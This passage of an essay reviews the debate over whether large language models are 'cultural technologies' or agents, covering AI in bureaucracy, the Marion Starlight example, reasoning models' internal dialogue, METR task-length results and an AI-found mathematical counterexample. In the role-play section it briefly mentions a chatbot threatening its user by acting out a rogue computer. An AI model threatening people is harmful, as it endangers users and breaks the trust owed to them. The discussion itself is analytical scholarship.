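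The disagreement over rare cases is more direct. Farrell and Shalizi quote Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argued in 2019 that an official can use an unfamiliar case to rethink a policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with too much confidence. Farrell and Shalizi think language models share this weakness. They also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who warns that AI summaries of public comments will capture the common themes but miss unusual comments containing information new to officials.

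In the tax example, by contrast, AI is the system that notices exceptions. One side is comparing AI with an attentive official, and the other with crude software. Agencies could learn a lot by testing officials, old software and new models on the same unusual cases, but neither work reports such a test.

Officials can also manipulate a model's input. China's leaders have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, which gave those officials a reason to distort the figures. Earlier, under Mao, exaggerated harvest statistics led the central authorities to take too much grain, and more than 30 million people starved. If leaders relied on AI reports instead, officials could tailor the underlying documents. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would end the struggle between leaders and subordinates, but human administrations have the same problem.

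Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to be useful in government. It could translate between the jargons of different armed services, or connect records in a Nebraska field office with statistics gathered in Florida. They warn that different jargons sometimes reflect real differences in how the services operate, and that the combined records would still leave things out.

### A hesitant bet about control

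The essay's main prediction, which it calls a "hesitant bet", is that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear. Because nobody knows exactly how a model simplifies its inputs, leaders will struggle to steer it precisely and officials will struggle to correct for what it leaves out. Farrell and Shalizi expect this to cause more political conflict, some of it over harms that people find hard to describe.

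Their Chicago example seems less reassuring. Farmers couldn't easily explain what was wrong, and this obscurity protected the elevator owners. Leaders can also influence a model without understanding its internal workings. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers can change hidden prompts quickly, and that Chinese developers train models to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The bet is therefore more convincing about fine control than about crude censorship.

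They also argue that speculation about AGI has already influenced policy by lending support to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal administration. Hammond had written a post called "DOGEmaxing" in January 2025. Two months later Dean Ball, who went on to draft much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described a future in which millions of AI agents would carry out an executive's orders in unison. Someone close to DOGE told either Farrell or Shalizi that losing expert staff would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026. These examples show that such ideas were circulating around DOGE, but not how much they affected the cuts. Farrell and Shalizi agree that the cuts had many other causes.

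In a newsletter post, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell contrasts DOGE with reformers who want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. He says the two differ over whom government should answer to, and admits that the reformers' vision of AI is "murkier".

Farrell and Shalizi say they are not testing AGI-centered accounts against their own, because a complex description is almost bound to be more accurate than a stylized argument and the comparison would unfairly favor them. That is reasonable for an essay that sets out a research program, but it leaves their firm conclusion that AI cannot replace bureaucracy resting on theory and historical examples. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a sympathetic response, notes that they also don't explain why the idea of a coming Singularity appeals so strongly to technology leaders. It offers a Marxist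 explanation, in which people mistake a product of human labor for an independent power.

Bullock, Hammond, Krier and Ball do not appear to have replied directly. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Hammond discussed private alternatives to government functions and Estonia's digital government as a model for the AGI era. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* explores decentralization and coordination in a world with AGI. These ideas do not closely resemble the single vast system that Farrell and Shalizi criticize.

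## Responses and the dispute over agency, 2025 to 2026

By August 2025 it was clear to Farrell that people who called language models a cultural technology did not all mean the same thing. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* he sorted them into four camps. He did not try to decide which was right, and he warned readers that he was closest to the first:

- Gopnikism, the article's own view, treats models as a way of passing on and recombining what people have learned from dealing with the world. Gopnik and her coauthors dispute that more data and computing power will turn such a system into an agent.
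- Interactionism, whose most important figure is the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, asks how people will interpret what models produce, given that human minds expect a speaker behind any speech. Sperber disputes that faithful copying explains cultural change, because people reshape stories and beliefs as they pass them on.
- Structuralism, which Leif Weatherby defends in his book *Language Machines*, treats language as a system that works largely independently of the world it describes and of what its speakers intend, so that a model of the system produces real culture. Weatherby disputes both the Gopnikist idea that culture gets its value from contact with the world and the interactionist focus on human minds.
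- Role play, the view of the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his coauthors Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, holds that a chatbot acts out characters from its training text and has no true self underneath. Shanahan also disputes the sharp line between agents and non-agents that the other arguments rely on.

Shanahan and his coauthors illustrate the role-play view with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start, whereas a model begins with many possible objects, rules some out with each answer, and settles on one only at the end. In the same way, a chatbot that threatens its user may be playing the rogue computer of science fiction. The threat could still be harmful if the chatbot were able to carry it out. Farrell thinks the role-play view is the most informative about how the cultural and agent-like sides of a model fit together.

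The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI* (2025), accepts the label but complains that people hear it as a put-down. AI enthusiasts wanted a story about general intelligence, so they are disappointed to hear that a model is "more like writing". He thinks the comparison should excite them, because writing let people step back from speech, examine it and build things that speech alone could not support, such as scientific papers. Models could let people do the same with styles, genres and habits of thought.

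Underwood's example is the "style reference" in the image generator Midjourney. A user chooses between pairs of contrasting images, and the program turns the choices into a code that works like a new adjective, which the user can apply strongly or faintly to any picture. Underwood imagines similar codes for ways of reasoning, drawn from models trained on different languages or historical periods. He doubts that this would make much money soon and admits that people could use it to manipulate a culture as well as to understand it.

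### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald raised one objection about agency before the article appeared, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They asked what would follow if a model were only a cultural technology. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare only because the original author did. If models are like photocopiers, the words they produce must also get their meaning from people.

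Lederman and Mahowald first defend this idea against the obvious objection that models write new sentences. They imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is new and false, but it makes sense because both the name and the sentence structure come from human writing. A language model does something similar on a larger scale. It learns from intelligible text and produces intelligible text, and if trained on gibberish, it would presumably produce gibberish.

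Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him that before, so its reference can't have come from the training text.

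The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, to have beliefs, desires and intentions is just to behave in ways that those states explain well. So anyone who gives this theory some credence should count the example as some evidence that models have such states. Lederman and Mahowald add that having them wouldn't imply anything like human intelligence, since rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires too.

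Lederman and Mahowald consider four replies, which trace the name's reference to the people who rated the model's answers, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the result. They think the last is the most promising. On this view, the name refers to Robespierre because a reader would take it that way. They hesitate because a reader could also make sense of a sentence that the wind happened to write in sand, though such a sentence means nothing. Their own defense of borrowed meaning suggests an answer, because the model's output depends on intelligible human writing and the wind's doesn't. But an account that needs both the reader and the training text is more complicated than saying that the model meant Robespierre, and they criticize the cultural technology view for this growing complexity.

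Shanahan's game of twenty questions also raises doubt about whether the model had picked anyone. Much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. Researchers could test this by stopping the game early, rerunning the model many times from that point, and asking each time who Marion Starlight was. If the model always answered Robespierre, that would be evidence of an intention, while answers naming different revolutionaries would be evidence of role play. Newer models might pass more easily because they can write down a choice in their reasoning before they answer.

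### Arguments inside a reasoning model

A more recent objection concerns these newer models, called reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen told Gopnik that the *Science* article had ignored them. She replied that they work like other models. She said the text they learn from contains not only facts but also patterns of reasoning, such as the steps people took to solve a math problem, and the models reproduce those patterns.

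Cowen said that GPT-5 outperforms a very good human lawyer on a typical query. Gopnik answered that a written legal code contains more law than any lawyer knows, but nobody considers it a lawyer. Cowen then said that GPT-5 also beats most human economists on problems he has just invented. The comparison with a legal code doesn't cover that case, because a code can't solve a new problem. Gopnik asked instead whether the model would reach a new insight about economics or only apply existing methods. Her account also leaves out the effect of training models by rewarding answers that have been checked as correct.

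*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined what reasoning models write as they work through problems. James Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* article, led the research with colleagues at Google. The team gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including one built from the same base model as each reasoning model. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer or a clash between two points of view.

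The reasoning models' working read much more like a discussion than that of ordinary models. After adjusting for length, the share of answers containing self-questioning was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart, and 45.9 points higher for QwQ-32B than for its counterpart. DeepSeek-R1's working also contained more internal argument on harder problems.

To find out whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues tested a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into 32,768 features and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" The model then played an arithmetic game in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing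 it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational feature improved accuracy by only about four points more than amplifying a random feature of another kind. Most of the gain therefore came from something particular to the surprise marker rather than from conversation in general. Amplifying the marker also made the model check its results and set intermediate goals more often, but Kim and colleagues estimate that these behaviors account for less than a quarter of the gain.

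A training experiment gives the conversational account better support. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers and proper formatting. As its accuracy in the arithmetic game rose from near zero to about 58%, it began to question and contradict itself more often. They also first trained some models on correct solutions written as dialogues, and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the models trained on dialogues scored about 38% and those trained on monologues 28%. With a different small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

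Gopnik could accept most of this, since people wrote the dialogues that models learned from. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the working shows a simulated group of people or a single mind that simulates a group. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, went further in *Import AI 444* (2026). He took the study and similar findings to mean that language models are "becoming alive", in the sense that they must simulate a world, including other minds, to solve hard problems. The study fits his reading, but it doesn't show that the simulated voices track anything outside the problem.

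### Evans and the next intelligence explosion

Two months later, Evans drew much larger conclusions with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They reject the idea of a single machine mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that intelligence has always grown through new forms of social organization, from primate groups to language, writing and bureaucracy. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next step to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

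Much of what Evans and his new coauthors argue continues the *Science* article, which they cite for the claim that models contain human social intelligence in an external form. That article had already raised the possibility of "society-like" groups of models and stressed the need for new institutions. Evans and his new coauthors are more specific about those institutions, calling for well-defined roles for AI agents, like those of judge and jury in a courtroom, and for AI systems in different branches of government that audit one another and the private sector. A labor department's system, for example, could check a company's hiring software for discrimination.

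Underwood gives a reason to be cautious about such audits. He argues that important decisions need independent people who can't edit or delete one another. An AI critic could help, but only if it were controlled by someone independent of the owner of the system it checks. Two government systems built on the same company's model might not be independent enough.

Evans's later essay is in tension with the 2025 article over agency. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans called large models "fundamentally different" from agents and described humans as the agents on whom cultural technologies depend. A year later, Evans wrote of "socially intelligent minds", most of them non-biological, and of an intelligence explosion that had already begun. Some of this is a difference in vocabulary, since the software industry uses "agent" for any program that carries out tasks on its own. But "minds" goes further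 than that usage, and Evans doesn't explain in the essay what changed.

Evans and colleagues also overstate their evidence. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of models such as DeepSeek-R1. The experiments that changed the amount of conversation used much smaller models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 itself is a statistical analysis of its answers.

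### What models did in 2026

Gopnik has kept to her view. The HowTheLightGetsIn festival's program note for her talk *human minds are not machines* describes large models as a cultural technology and children as explorers who learn by experimenting and playing. She has also said what would change her mind. She told Cowen she would be impressed by models that designed experiments and found out something new about the world. Cowen said they already do this in biology, but she didn't address that example. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she asked at a talk in Los Angeles for a system that could explore the external world on its own and change what it thought as a result.

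Two results from late 2026 bear on these tests and on the article's definition of an agent, though neither was designed to. The first comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people took to finish them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart. The update adds much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

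Steady progress on increasingly long tasks is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't act. A system that completes a long programming task has to run code, notice what fails and change its plan. It therefore perceives and acts on an environment and revises its picture of that environment as results come in. However, the environment is only a computer. METR also chose the goals, so the result leaves open whether these systems set new goals of their own, which is also part of the article's definition.

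METR's less checkable tasks are closer to what Gopnik asked for. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, a kind of experimental design, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

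The second result is a mathematical discovery about the invariant subspace problem, which is roughly the question of whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades when Anthropic published a proof on 2 December 2026 that the answer is no. An internal version of its model Claude had constructed a transformation with no such part, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable version of the proof, which passed three independent checking programs (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

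The counterexample is a serious problem for the claim that models only transmit what people already know. In 2023 Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik doubted that a model could reach a solution unlike anything on record, and the counterexample is one. Most human proofs recombine known techniques, so a defender who dismissed the counterexample for doing the same would have to accept that few mathematicians are innovators.

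The proof doesn't meet Gopnik's other test, because nobody has to explore the physical world to find a counterexample in mathematics. Logic corrects mistakes there as experiments do in science, and a computer can apply it. Together with METR's findings, this suggests a narrower version of her claim. Models can discover new things where they get reliable feedback, but the evidence that they can do so is much weaker where feedback is slow, expensive or a matter of judgment. Children do well in those settings, and Gopnik has drawn this contrast between children and models throughout.

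### Can a social technology also be an agent?

The article presents "cultural and social technology" as an alternative to "agent", but the first label describes what something does among people and the second describes how it behaves and works. A company can be both. It coordinates people by processing information, which makes it a social technology, and it also owns property, makes plans and has its own legal standing. Evans and colleagues say that corporations and states act with a "collective agency" that no individual member fully controls.

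Farrell or Shalizi could reply that a company's agency comes from its employees, who do the perceiving and deciding and without whom it would stop. That is a good reason not to treat a company as a mind, but it works less well for AI. As Shalizi himself pointed out in 2023, a trained model does not run on people in the way a market or a corporation does. If a model completes a long task while its user is asleep, no employee is doing the perceiving and deciding.

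Another option is a weaker notion than agency. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) call language models "social actors" because their answers influence what people do, but state that the term implies neither consciousness nor moral agency. Their main concern is that people may act on a model's advice without checking it, and that later models will learn from behavior that earlier ones shaped. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common such delegation is. The definition is useful for studying these effects but too broad to settle the dispute, since a newspaper also influences what its readers do.

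Clarifying what "model" covers is a more promising way to narrow the disagreement. On its own, a language model only turns text into probabilities for the next word. METR tests larger systems, in which a model has tools and a record of its earlier steps, and a program keeps calling it until the task is done. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) calls such systems "effective engineering" that produces agent-like behavior on bounded problems, and suggests that their agency may be only a simulation.

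If the article's claim concerns the bare model, it is compatible with most of the evidence from 2026. The model would still be a summary of human culture, reshaped by training, and the agent would be something engineers build with it. But the claim would have little bearing on the products people use. A brain removed from its body can't act either, but this doesn't mean that animals aren't agents.

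The claim is harder to defend if it covers the whole system, though one important difference from people and animals remains. A system can write down what it learns during a task and use those notes later, but the numbers inside the model normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again. A two-year-old's mind changes as she explores a kitchen. For an interpretationist, the difference matters only if it shows up in behavior, and with good enough notes it might not. Gopnik, who asks for a system that changes what it thinks, would have to say whether keeping notes counts as such a change.

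The policies she favors don't depend on whether AI systems are agents. A law on liability for misinformation, for example, could apply both to a chatbot and to a system that carries out long tasks alone. After the Los Angeles talk, some listeners worried that she was underestimating the danger of AI systems that influence life-and-death decisions. She said she had not meant to play down the stakes and called for legislation, noting that even a hot-dog stand has to follow many regulations. She wants to give creators a share of the profits from their work, establish clear legal responsibility for misinformation, and address the power of the few companies that control advanced AI. These proposals go further than the 2025 article.
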